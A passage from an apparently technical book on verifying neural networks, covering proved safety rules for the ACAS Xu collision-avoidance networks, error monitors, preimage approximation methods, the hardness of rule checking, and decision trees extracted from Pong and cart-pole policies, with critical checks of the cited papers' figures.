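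An input property of this network can involve hundreds of inequalities, so Gopinath and colleagues looked for simpler rules inside each region. They used a linear programming solver, a standard optimisation program, to find a range for each input, making the ranges as wide as it can while ensuring that every combination of values in them satisfies all the inequalities. Together the ranges form a box, such as −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −3 ≤ x₂ ≤ −2 in the two-input example. A box inside a proved region is a safety bound expressed as one interval per input.

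The paper singles out two boxes for ACAS Xu:

| Input | Box for "clear of conflict" | Box for "strong left" |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 31,900 to 37,976 | 499 |
| θ | 1.684 to 2.5133 | −3.14 to −0.314 |
| ψ | −2.83 | −3.14 to 0 |
| Drone's speed | 414.3 to 506.86 | 100 to 571 |
| Intruder's speed | 300 | 0 to 150 |

(The paper prints the limits on θ for "strong left" in reverse order.) Both rules make sense. In the "clear of conflict" box, the intruder is about six miles away, beside or behind the drone, and flying in nearly the opposite direction. In the "strong left" box, the intruder is very close on the right, so the drone should turn left.

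Experts on the system confirmed rules of this kind as valid and new. But some of the boxes came from patterns that the verifier failed to prove within 12 hours. The "strong left" box is probably one of them, because all 3,600 proved input properties concern "clear of conflict". The experts' approval of such a box means that its advice would be right, but it is not evidence that the network gives that advice everywhere in the box.

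Proving that the network follows a pattern doesn't show that the pattern is safe. The paper's appendix lists 20 boxes from proved patterns, all for the output "clear of conflict". In one of them, θ runs from −3.13 to 1.14 and ψ is −3.14, which includes an intruder straight ahead and flying directly towards the drone. At the shortest distance and highest speeds in the box, the two would meet in about 15 seconds. The θ range is probably a misprint, since θ varies by at most 0.42 in each of the other 19 boxes. If it is correct, the verifier has proved that the network gives no warning in an encounter where most people would want one.

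Another way to simplify a rule is to start from one input and find out which of its values matter. For an intruder 48,608 feet directly behind the drone and heading almost directly away, the researchers found that the network always advised "clear of conflict", whatever the speed of either aircraft. Experts confirmed this rule too, and it makes sense because the two aircraft move apart at any speed.

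Boxes can also describe errors. The digit network misclassified one image of a 1 as a 2, and a box around that image contained many more images that the network misclassified in the same way. Gopinath and colleagues suggest using these images to find the cause and retrain the network.

### Proving a known requirement in two steps

Sometimes the requirement already exists and only the proof is missing. Let A be a region of inputs, B the required output and σ a pattern in a middle layer. If every input in A produces σ, and σ guarantees B, then every input in A gives B:

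A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B, therefore A ⇒ B

Splitting the proof helps because each half deals with only part of the network. One requirement for ACAS Xu is that the network should answer "clear of conflict" when an intruder is on the left, at least 36,000 feet away and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, within certain ranges of speed. All 195 recorded inputs in this region that got that answer had the large layer 5 pattern. Proving σ ⇒ B took five minutes, once the researchers had fixed 48 units, and proving A ⇒ σ took two. Learning the patterns took another four and a half minutes, for a total of about eleven and a half. Reluplex needed 31 minutes to prove the requirement directly.

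Two other requirements were harder because no single pattern covered the whole region. For the larger region, the pattern covered 5,276 of the 7,618 recorded inputs. The researchers proved the covered part in an hour and divided the rest into parallel jobs, the longest of which took 2 hours and 10 minutes. This result is valuable because a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. For the smaller region, the covered part took six minutes and the longest remaining job 90 minutes, compared with five hours for a direct proof. These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because they count only the longest of the parallel jobs.

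This use of extracted rules doesn't require anyone to decide whether a rule is safe, because people wrote the requirement beforehand. They may still have written it incorrectly. The original version of the paper misstated all three requirements, and a later version corrects them.

### Prophecy and larger networks

The 2025 tool Prophecy automates this procedure and extends it from on-off patterns to thresholds, such as "unit 4 is at most 1,742.2". For its digit network, the on-off rule for the digit 2 covered 18% of the test images that the network correctly read as a 2, while the threshold rule for the digit 5 covered 78% of the correctly read 5s. The verifier fully proved only the threshold rule.

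When a proof fails, Prophecy narrows the region in two stages. It first fixes the layer's activations to those of one training example, and then fixes the input to that example as well. Gopinath and colleagues point out that the last stage always succeeds, so the procedure always ends. But a proof at that stage only confirms the network's answer for one input it has already processed. A report that Prophecy has proved a rule is therefore of little use unless it also gives the stage at which the proof succeeded.

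For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they looked for rules that predict whether it will label a picture of a car or truck correctly, without attempting a proof. The rule for mistakes had 100% precision in training but only 36% on test images. A rule for correct answers, with six conditions, held for all 277 training images it covered, and its precision on test images was 67%.

The rules are weaker than even these figures suggest. The published percentages imply that the test set contained 149 images, of which CLIP had labelled 100 correctly, so picking images at random would give a precision of 67% for correct answers and 33% for mistakes. The rule for correct answers was no better than chance, and the rule for mistakes was right about 4 of the 11 images it covered, too few to show that it is better than chance. The rules had no exceptions in training, but that means little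 because, with so many activations to choose from and only about 350 training images, a tree can easily find conditions that separate the two groups by luck.

The researchers also tried separate rules for cars and trucks. The rule for correctly labelled cars had a test precision of 59%. But CLIP had labelled 50 of the 71 cars in the test set correctly, so a rule that predicted a correct label for every car would have had a precision of 70%. On this evidence, the method has yet to find a useful rule about CLIP's mistakes, although Gopinath and colleagues say the CLIP rules "show potential".

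### Extracted rules as run-time monitors

Even unproven rules about mistakes would be useful, because a program could check them while the network runs and raise an alarm when an answer is likely to be wrong. Prophecy can learn patterns for right and wrong answers in several layers. For each new input, it uses the patterns in each layer to label the network's answer "correct" or "incorrect", then takes the majority label, or "uncertain" if there is a tie. Researchers have used similar patterns to detect inputs that an attacker has poisoned.

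Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, compared Prophecy with two other monitors. DeepInfer works backwards from the output to conditions that the inputs should meet. SelfChecker compares the activations in each layer with those typical of each class. They scored all three with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

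TP is the number of wrong answers that raised an alarm, FN the number that did not, FP the number of false alarms, and TN the number of right answers without an alarm. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random alarms score about 0. The coefficient suits this task because errors are rare, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would still have high accuracy.

| Monitor | Average for 29 networks on tabular data | Network for CIFAR-10 photographs |
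|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Prophecy with balanced training data | not tested | 0.50 |

On the photographs, Prophecy's rules caught only 91 of 1,860 errors. Pinconschi and colleagues suspected that the network had made too few mistakes on its training data for the tree to learn from. When they trained the tree on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the monitor caught 1,511 of 2,043 errors, or 74%, which supports their explanation. It also raised 1,423 false alarms, nearly half of all its alarms. That rate may be more acceptable when a person can quickly recheck a photograph than when a drone has only seconds to act.

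The study's ranking of the three monitors is doubtful. Its description of one network trained on bank customers reports 202 errors, but the scores for the same network imply 232 errors for Prophecy, 538 for SelfChecker and 648 for DeepInfer. For all 30 networks, the number of DeepInfer verdicts counted as right (TP + TN) exactly equals the number of right answers the network gave. This can hardly be a coincidence, and it suggests that DeepInfer's scores measure something other than its ability to detect errors. Pinconschi and colleagues complain that earlier papers define these counts inconsistently. They reproduced SelfChecker's published results on the one network available, but could only partly reproduce DeepInfer's.

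The poor result for Prophecy on photographs is more credible because two of the tool's developers, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, co-wrote the study and had no reason to make it look bad. All three monitors depend on new inputs resembling the training data, so they may fail in unfamiliar situations, where a network is most likely to make mistakes.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Every rule that the verifier proved for ACAS Xu covers one advisory from one network. Avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories, often from several of the 45 networks, while both aircraft keep moving, so a network could satisfy every proved rule and still contribute to a crash.

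*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined the networks in such a loop and found encounters that end unsafely. In one, an intruder approaches from behind, and the distance falls from 4,208 to 1,787 feet over 12 consecutive steps. The networks output a weak right turn nine times and then a strong right turn three times. Each advisory looks reasonable, so an expert reviewing them one at a time might well approve them all. Finding the danger required a model of how the aircraft move, which none of the extracted rules contain.

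The 45 networks are a compressed version of an early ACAS Xu prototype, and the system has been developed further since. sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021) describes its first industry standard, and AeroXplorer's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Pave the Way for Next Gen Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that flight tests with remotely piloted aircraft have shown that ACAS X can detect and avoid other traffic. The rules proved for the networks can't be assumed to hold for the system in those tests.

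## Small control networks: computing all the inputs that lead to an output

The proofs about ACAS Xu started from a pattern of activations and established which advisory follows. It is also possible to start from the output: choose one that would be dangerous and compute every input that produces it. Mathematicians call this set of inputs the preimage. For a network f, a range of permitted inputs C and a set of outputs O, it is

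f⁻¹(O) = { x in C : f(x) is in O }

If O is the output "accelerate", the network accelerates everywhere inside the preimage and nowhere outside it. The edge of the preimage is therefore the most exact safety bound possible. Computing the preimage takes too long for most networks, so researchers approximate it with a simpler shape that either contains it or fits inside it.

### Passing intervals backward through a network

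Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis (1994), which he used to prove rules about an XOR network, gives every unit a range of possible activations. A forward pass computes each unit's range from those of the units that feed into it. A backward pass starts from a restriction on a unit's output and removes any values of earlier units that are incompatible with it. The program repeats both passes until the ranges stop shrinking.

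Suppose a car's controller consists of a single unit. It receives the distance d to the next obstacle and the car's speed s, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes ReLU(2d − s − 0.5). The car accelerates if the result is at least 1.

- Forward: the sum lies between 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the output lies between 0 and 1.5.
- Backward: for the output to be at least 1, 2d must be at least 1.5 + s. Speed cannot be below 0, so d must be at least 0.75. Distance cannot be above 1, so s must be at most 0.5.

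Every input that makes the car accelerate therefore lies in the box where d is at least 0.75 and s is at most 0.5. This proves the safety bound that the controller never accelerates when d is below 0.75.

The same passes can test a proposed rule. The program assumes the rule's condition and the opposite of its conclusion, for example that d is at most 0.7 and the car accelerates. The forward pass then gives an output of at most 0.9, which contradicts the required 1. No counterexample can exist, so the rule holds. If no contradiction appears, the rule may be true or false.

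The box also contains harmless inputs, such as d = 0.8 and s = 0.4, for which the output is only 0.7. The true preimage is a triangle with half the box's area. The largest box that fits inside the triangle has d above 0.875 and s below 0.25, and covers half of it. The two boxes prove different things:

| Approximation | What it proves | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outer (contains the preimage) | Outside the shape, the network never gives the output | It includes inputs that give some other output |
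| Inner (fits inside the preimage) | Inside the shape, the network always gives the output | It leaves out inputs that do give the output |

Showing that a network avoids a forbidden output, such as accelerating towards an obstacle, requires an outer approximation of the inputs that lead to that output, while showing that it gives a required output, such as braking, requires an inner approximation. An inner approximation of the inputs that lead to a forbidden output cannot show that any input is safe, but it helps with debugging because every input in it is a counterexample.

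### Sloping lines and cuts

Plain intervals become too wide in larger networks because they ignore how the units' values depend on each other. For example, suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The output y is always 0, but each unit on its own ranges from 0 to 1, so interval analysis gives only the bounds −1 and 1 for y.

Current methods keep track of how each unit depends on the input. If a unit's sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, two straight lines enclose its output:

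αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The program can use any α from 0 to 1. In the example, α = ½ gives the lines ½x and ½x + ½. Subtracting one unit from the other cancels the x terms, so y must lie between −½ and ½. Splitting the input range at x = 0 makes the bound exact, because both units output x when x is positive and 0 when it is negative, so y is 0 in both cases.

Combining such lines layer by layer produces two linear functions, a lower one that is never above the network's score and an upper one that is never below it. If the network gives the output in question whenever the score is at least 0, the inputs for which the lower function is at least 0 form an inner approximation, and those for which the upper function is at least 0 form an outer one.

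### Enclosing the preimage from outside

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) describes an outer method called INVPROP. For a given direction in the input space, it computes a limit that no input in the preimage can cross, like the earlier bound of 0.75 on distance. Limits in many directions together enclose the preimage. Like Thrun's backward pass, INVPROP uses the restriction on the output to tighten the ranges in earlier layers. Tighter ranges in one layer help tighten the others, so INVPROP repeats the process. On the benchmark described next, this repetition shrank the enclosed volume about 10,000-fold.

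In the benchmark, a small network controls the acceleration of an object moving along a line. The inputs are the object's position and velocity, and the obstacle is a small region of positions and velocities. Kotha and colleagues combined the controller and the equations of motion into one network, with layers of 12, 7 and 2 units, and chained ten copies of it. The preimage of the obstacle is the set of states from which the object would reach it ten steps later. This analysis covers a series of control decisions, while the rules proved about ACAS Xu covered only single advisories. However, it relies on the equations of motion being right.

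INVPROP took 18 seconds to compute an enclosure 1.46 times as large as the true set. ReBreach-LP, the best earlier method available, took 43 seconds, and its enclosure was about 4,000 times too large. An enclosure that large is still correct, but it is useless in practice because it includes a vast number of harmless states among the dangerous ones.

A second benchmark, a simulated quadrotor drone, uses a network with six inputs and layers of 26, 26, 9, 9 and 3 units. INVPROP produced an enclosure with a volume of 0.0000249 in 214 seconds, while ReBreach-LP took 662 seconds to produce one with a volume of 0.064. The paper says INVPROP's enclosure is 257 times smaller, but the two volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570, so one of the published numbers must be wrong.

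Straight-line limits can only produce a convex shape, one without dents or gaps. Kotha and colleagues also enclosed the inputs that a network with two layers of 200 units classifies as familiar, which do not form a convex set. Computing each limit exactly took 26 minutes, and the enclosure was still 47% too large. When they ran INVPROP separately on four quarters of the input space, the combined enclosure was 14% too large and took 12 seconds.

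### Filling the preimage from inside

Xiyue Zhang, Benjie Wang and Marta Kwiatkowska developed an inner method in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023). Their later program, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, describe, can produce both kinds of approximation. It works as follows:

1. Compute linear bounds for the whole input region. These define a polytope, a shape with flat sides.
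2. Sample random inputs to estimate how much of the preimage the polytope misses, or how far it extends beyond it.
3. Cut the region in two, choosing the input whose division should improve the fit most.
4. Compute new bounds in each half. Then cut whichever piece has the largest remaining gap, and continue until the fit is good enough.

The program can stop at any time because each polytope is valid once it has been computed. Cutting along inputs works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of every input once creates 2ᵈ pieces for d inputs, so for images the program instead cuts at the points where individual units switch on.

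One test network takes a position on a two-by-two grid and outputs which of four parking lots it belongs to. For lot 1, one of the first outer bounds is −0.01x₁ − x₂ + 1.18 ≥ 0, so the network never chooses lot 1 when x₂ is above 1.18. The real lot ends at x₂ = 1, so this bound doesn't rule out the network wrongly choosing lot 1 in a strip 0.18 wide. Further cuts could narrow the strip or show that the network does make this mistake.

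The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for five control tasks. VCAS advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, Cartpole balances a pole on a cart, Lunarlander lands a spacecraft, and Dubinsrejoin steers an aircraft back to a position near its leader. The percentages compare the volume of each approximation with that of the preimage, and the number of polytopes is in brackets.

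| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 20 | 94.5% (4), 1.1 s | 108% (4), 1.1 s |
| VCAS | 4 | 21 | 90.8% (15), 10.8 s | 104% (1), 1.0 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 64 + 64 | 75.5% (66), 31 s | 125% (22), 11 s |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 64 + 64 | 75.1% (97), 76 s | 125% (90), 72 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 256 + 256 | 75.0% (677), 590 s | 124% (43), 42 s |

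The percentages mostly reflect the targets at which the program stopped, which were looser for the last three tasks. They are also estimates from random samples. The proof establishes that an inner shape lies within the preimage, but not how much of the preimage it fills. An older exact method averaged 53 minutes on the parking task and 106 minutes on VCAS, and could not handle the other three networks.

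Zhang and colleagues also used inner approximations to check for what share of inputs a network outputs the correct action. In one Lunarlander scenario, the craft is falling fast and should fire its main engine. After seven minutes, the program had found polytopes that fill 90% of the volume of the scenario's input region, and the network fires the main engine everywhere inside them. In the remaining 10%, the network might or might not fire it. The network could still fire the engine in fewer than 90% of real landings, because those may be concentrated in the part that the polytopes leave out.

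### Faster proofs and statistical shortcuts

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this problem with a program called PREMAP2. Users can give more weight to some inputs, such as those from likely or dangerous situations. After each cut at a unit, the program also works backward to tighten the ranges of earlier layers and the inputs.

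They report that PREMAP2 is at least ten times faster than the original on the control tasks. But they made both programs cut at units, and they acknowledge that cutting along inputs may suit some of these tasks better. On one small Dubinsrejoin region, Zhang and colleagues had found that the original program needed 2 polytopes and under 4 seconds when it cut along inputs, but 226 polytopes and 35 seconds when it cut at units. The tenfold gain may therefore shrink or disappear on tasks where the original program runs better by cutting along inputs.

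A bigger saving is possible for anyone willing to give up proof. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, train many shallow decision trees on 20,000 random inputs and the network's outputs. Every path whose examples all have the desired output defines a candidate box. The program then tests new random points from the box and discards it if one of them fails. It chooses the number of tests by the same reasoning as the 3/n limit on failures after n clean tests, but for any confidence level 1 − δ and any required share R of correct inputs:

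n = ln δ / ln R

For 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box is right, n is 1,379.

On Dubinsrejoin, this method covered 90.1% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. PREMAP, with the same target of 90%, covered 78.7% with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds. About 0.3% of the volume of the statistical boxes was wrong, compared with 3.4% without the additional tests.

As with overall fidelity, even an error this small could fall on the inputs that cause a crash. The confidence level applies to each box separately, and the trees can supply thousands of candidates, so a few bad boxes may pass by chance.

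Another option is to train a model whose preimages are easy to compute. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, propose models of the form

F(x) = minᵣ [ βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x)) ]

where dᵣ is the distance from a learned centre, possibly stretched in some directions, βᵣ is a constant, and φᵣ is a function that always increases with distance. For F(x) to be at most g, at least one of the terms must be at most g, so x must be close enough to at least one centre. The preimage is therefore a union of ellipsoids. With one input and the two terms x² and 1 + |x − 3|, for example, F is at most 2 when x lies between −1.41 and 1.41 or between 2 and 4.

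These preimages are exact for the trained model, but the model may still describe the world incorrectly. Like Łukasiewicz networks, such models also have to replace a network already in use. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) instead uses approximate preimages while training networks that certify a control system's safety, which reduces the number of rounds of checking and retraining.

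### Fanoos: describing regions in words

A list of 677 polytopes in eight dimensions is a correct description, but it is too complex for a person to understand. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) describes a program that turns such regions into words. A user can ask when a system does something, what it does in certain situations, or when a particular combination of the two occurs. One example question for a robot is "when do you move at low speed or steer to left?"

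Fanoos divides the input space into boxes and passes each one forward through the network as a set of intervals. It discards boxes that cannot match the user's question and cuts the others into two or three pieces. It then searches a library of terms for ones that hold throughout a box, such as "close to target position", and picks a small set that describes all the boxes. If no term fits a box, it prints the numerical ranges. Users can ask for a more abstract answer or a less abstract one.

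The boxes form an outer approximation, so the answer covers every situation that matches the question but may also include some that don't. Describing the boxes in words can make the answer even broader, because "close to target position" may be true of many inputs outside the box it describes. If users add "usually" to the question, they get an answer based on random samples instead, with no guarantee.

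As with fuzzy rules, someone has to define the terms. Bayani and Mitsch suggest, for example, that "high" could mean the top 10% of values in a sample. A reader with a different threshold in mind could misunderstand an answer that is formally correct. Bayani and Mitsch demonstrated the program on a controller for a double pendulum and on a model of computer processor usage.

### Counting the regions

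The exact methods are slow because a ReLU network can divide its input space into an enormous number of regions, each with its own linear formula. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary. With one input, n boundaries are n points, which cut a line into n + 1 pieces. With two inputs they are lines, which cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. In general, n units on d inputs create at most

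C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n units. For one layer of 50 units on five inputs, as in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, the sum is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

That is far below the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) conceivable combinations of on and off, most of which no input can produce. But an ACAS Xu network has five more hidden layers, each of which can cut the regions further.

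Real networks may have far fewer regions than the formula allows. The VCAS networks have 21 hidden units, and three of their inputs varied in the tests, so the formula allows up to 1,562 regions. But the exact preimages consisted of 131 polytopes on average.

*An Exact Transformation from Deep Neural Networks to Multi-Class Multivariate Decision Trees* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) converts a whole ReLU network into a decision tree. Each test in the tree checks whether one unit is on. A path that determines this for every unit ends with the linear formula for the network's scores. The tree may need a path for every region, and if the program does not remove impossible combinations of on and off units, it has 2ᵐ paths for m hidden units.

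Nguyen and colleagues tried this on networks with two hidden layers of five units, whose trees can have up to 1,024 paths. After pruning, the trees for 16 standard datasets averaged between 10 and 81 paths and had the same accuracy as the networks on test data. But the pruning relied on sample data, so only the full tree is guaranteed to match the network on every input.

Even a short exact tree can be hard to read. For a network that recognises human skin from a pixel's colour, one path had 11 inequalities such as −0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > −5.23, where B, G and R are the amounts of blue, green and red. An ordinary tree trained on the same network's outputs gave a rule with three conditions: B above 92, G at most 157 and R above 231. But such trees averaged only 86.8% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for the networks and their exact trees.

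### Why checking a rule can be hard

Checking one rule doesn't require listing all the regions, but it can still be very hard. Wurm proved that it is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Being in co-NP means that every false rule has a short disproof, which here is a list of which units are on and which conditions hold. Given that list, a computer can quickly find a counterexample by solving linear inequalities. "Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP.

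The proof of hardness turns a famous logic problem, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Wurm builds a network from the formula, using a function "clip" that limits a number to the range from 0 to 1 and takes only a few ReLU units:

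- Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, with two units. One computes clip(2xᵢ − 1), which is positive only if xᵢ is above ½ and stands for "true". The other computes clip(1 − 2xᵢ), which is positive only if xᵢ is below ½ and stands for "false".
- Each clause becomes a unit that adds up the three units for its parts and clips the sum. It outputs 0 if all three are 0.
- With q clauses, the output is ReLU(c₁ + … + c_q − (q − 1)), where the c's are the clause units. It reaches 1 only if every clause unit is at 1.

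The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". If some choice of true and false satisfies the formula, setting the true inputs to 1 and the false ones to 0 gives an output of 1, so the rule is false. Conversely, if any input gives an output of 1, every clause contains a positive unit, and rounding each xᵢ to 0 or 1 gives a choice that satisfies the formula. The rule therefore holds exactly when no choice satisfies the formula. The network is not much larger than the formula, so a method that quickly checked every rule on every ReLU network would also solve 3SAT quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

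Computing an exact preimage is even harder in theory. Marzari and colleagues cite a proof that it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3SAT formula.

These results concern the worst case over all networks and rules, so they do not show that any particular network is hard to check. Wurm's construction uses one input per variable, so a five-input network can only represent formulas with five variables, which can be solved by trying all 32 choices. A five-input controller may still be slow to check because of its many layers, as with the ACAS Xu proofs that took hours, but this construction does not explain that slowness.

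Large networks can also be easy to check for some rules. Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on an object-detection network with 167,000 units and 464 rules stating that certain changes to an image do not affect the result. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 348 of the rules in less than four seconds each. Of the other 116, it proved 48 within the five-minute time limit, and adding INVPROP raised that number to 54. All 464 rules concerned the same network, so nobody could have predicted from its size alone which rules would be proved quickly.

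## Pong: a decision tree extracted from a game-playing network

Because proofs about networks can be slow, some researchers extract a decision tree from a network and prove properties of the tree instead. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this for networks that play the video game Pong or balance a pole on a moving cart. Its method, VIPER, produces trees that a solver can check in seconds.

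The networks had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, such as points in a game. A policy is a function that gives an action for every state of the game. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. V(s) is the expected total reward from following the policy from state s.

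### Why copying recorded games fails

A decision tree trained to copy the network's policy from recordings of its games can match the network's action in 99% of the recorded states and still play badly. In a game of 200 moves, an error rate of 1% per move gives an 87% chance of at least one error. After an error, the ball and paddle may be in positions that never came up in the network's own games. The tree has no examples of these positions, so its next move is little better than a guess, which leads to more errors.

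VIPER therefore collects examples from the tree's games too:

1. Let the network play, and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a sample from all the records so far, favouring states in which a wrong action would be costly, and grow a tree on it.
3. Let the tree play. For each state it reaches, record the action the network would have taken there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the tree that plays best.

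TREPAN also had the network label new inputs, but it generated them at random, whereas VIPER finds them by playing. The weight of a state in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The weight is the difference in reward between following the network and taking the worst possible action. It is near zero when the ball is far away and the paddle can recover from any move, and high when one wrong move would lose the point.

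When a network outputs action probabilities instead of Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of the Q-value. The weight then measures how much the network's probabilities differ between actions, which may not match how much a mistake would reduce future reward.

### When agreement favours the worse policy

Bastani and colleagues prove that judging policies only by their agreement with the network can favour the worse of two. In their example, with numbers filled in, a player starts at square 0 of a corridor that runs from −10 to 10 and has 33 moves. Square −9 has an exit downwards worth 33 points, square −10 is a dead end worth nothing, and square 10 ends the game with 32.5 points. Under the best policy, the player walks left to −9 and takes the exit. A player to the right of the start turns back, unless already at 10.

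| | Always go left | Always go right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that agree with the best policy | 10 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Points | 0 | 32.5 |
| Total cost of its moves | 33 | 0.5 |

The loss from a move is V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), where π(s) is the action that the judged policy takes in s. Going right loses nothing until square 9, because before then the player can still turn back and collect 33 points. The policy that goes left has no loss until square −9, where moving left loses all the reward. Over a whole game, the losses add up to exactly how much less reward a policy earns than the best one, so they rank the two policies correctly.

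But VIPER's weights use the points lost by taking the worst action, not the action the tree takes. In the original example, moving down anywhere except at −9 ends the game with nothing. The worst action therefore loses 33 points in every square from −9 to 9, so all these squares get the same weight and always going left looks better again. The theorem justifies weighting by the exact number of points lost, which VIPER's weights only approximate.

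### What the proofs cover

In all three tasks below, the network and the tree both earned the maximum reward in simulation. A tree's nodes are its tests and end points.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Maximum reward | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | Near each of five states, the tree's move does not change |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | After a repair, the tree never loses |
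| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, under simplified physics |

The Atari network worked from images, but Bastani and colleagues converted these into a few numbers for the tree, such as the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle. A perfect tree needed 769 nodes with the weights and 7,967 without them. The benefit of the weights may depend on the setup, however. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size played Atari Pong about equally well. They suggest several possible reasons, including poorly estimated Q-values and the different kind of test their trees use.

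Bastani and colleagues had no model of how the Atari game works, so they could not prove that the tree wins. They did prove, for each of five random states, that the tree's move stays the same as long as no input changes by more than a certain amount, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Each proof took less than three seconds. Reluplex, applied to a separate network trained on the same kind of inputs, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

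The toy version of Pong has one paddle at the bottom of the screen, walls on the other three sides, and simple, fully known physics. Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints, to search for a starting state in the upper half of the screen from which the ball does not come back up within 40 steps. If no such state exists, the ball always returns to the upper half, where the same argument applies again, so the tree never loses.

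Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case by hand and found that they could fix it either by adding a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer move in the problem region, or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either fix, Z3 proved in under five seconds that no counterexample remained. Lengthening the paddle makes the game easier and leaves the tree unchanged, so the proof for that fix does not apply to the original game.

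The cart-pole tree has a single test and two actions. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the controller brings the pole back to upright after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. They therefore proved stability for another tree, extracted from a conventional controller instead of a neural network. That controller was calculated from the equations of motion.

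### Beyond the first ten steps

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, showed that a ten-step proof covers little. They used VIPER to train 21 new cart-pole trees and picked three that scored at least 490 out of 500, along with three high-scoring trees trained directly, without a network to imitate. Their verifier starts with a box containing all the starting states, splits it along the tree's tests, moves each piece one step forward and repeats. It proved all six trees safe for ten steps but proved none of them safe for 200.

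A failed proof can be a false alarm, because the verifier makes the pieces slightly too large. But König and colleagues found real failures in two of the VIPER trees. One failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 games would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

Bastani and colleagues repaired their toy Pong tree by hand. König and colleagues automate the repair by tracing each counterexample back several steps and training the tree further from there. They tested this on directly trained trees. For cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, though the average reward fell from 496 to 423. In a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting state. Further training without counterexamples achieved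 this in 46 of 60 runs, so much of the improvement came from more training.

### Why the proof does not carry over to the network

All these proofs are about a tree playing in a model of the game. Suppose a tree provably never loses toy Pong and agrees with the network in 99.9% of tested states. The network could still make a losing move in the other 0.1%. The network also may not share the tree's faults. The toy Pong counterexample made the tree lose but not the original network, and Bastani and colleagues write that they cannot know whether the network has other counterexamples. A proof that the tree and the network agree in every reachable state would extend the guarantee to the network, but it would require verifying the network, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary.

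Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to connect the two with a bound. They extracted trees from networks that steer a team of five simulated drones. Suppose the trees have a probability p of causing a collision in a game of H steps, and a network disagrees with its tree in a share ε of states. The networks' probability of a collision is then at most

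p + Hε

With p = 0.003, H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the bound is about 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound is uninformative. Guaranteeing a collision probability below 1% would require disagreement in fewer than about one state in 29,000.

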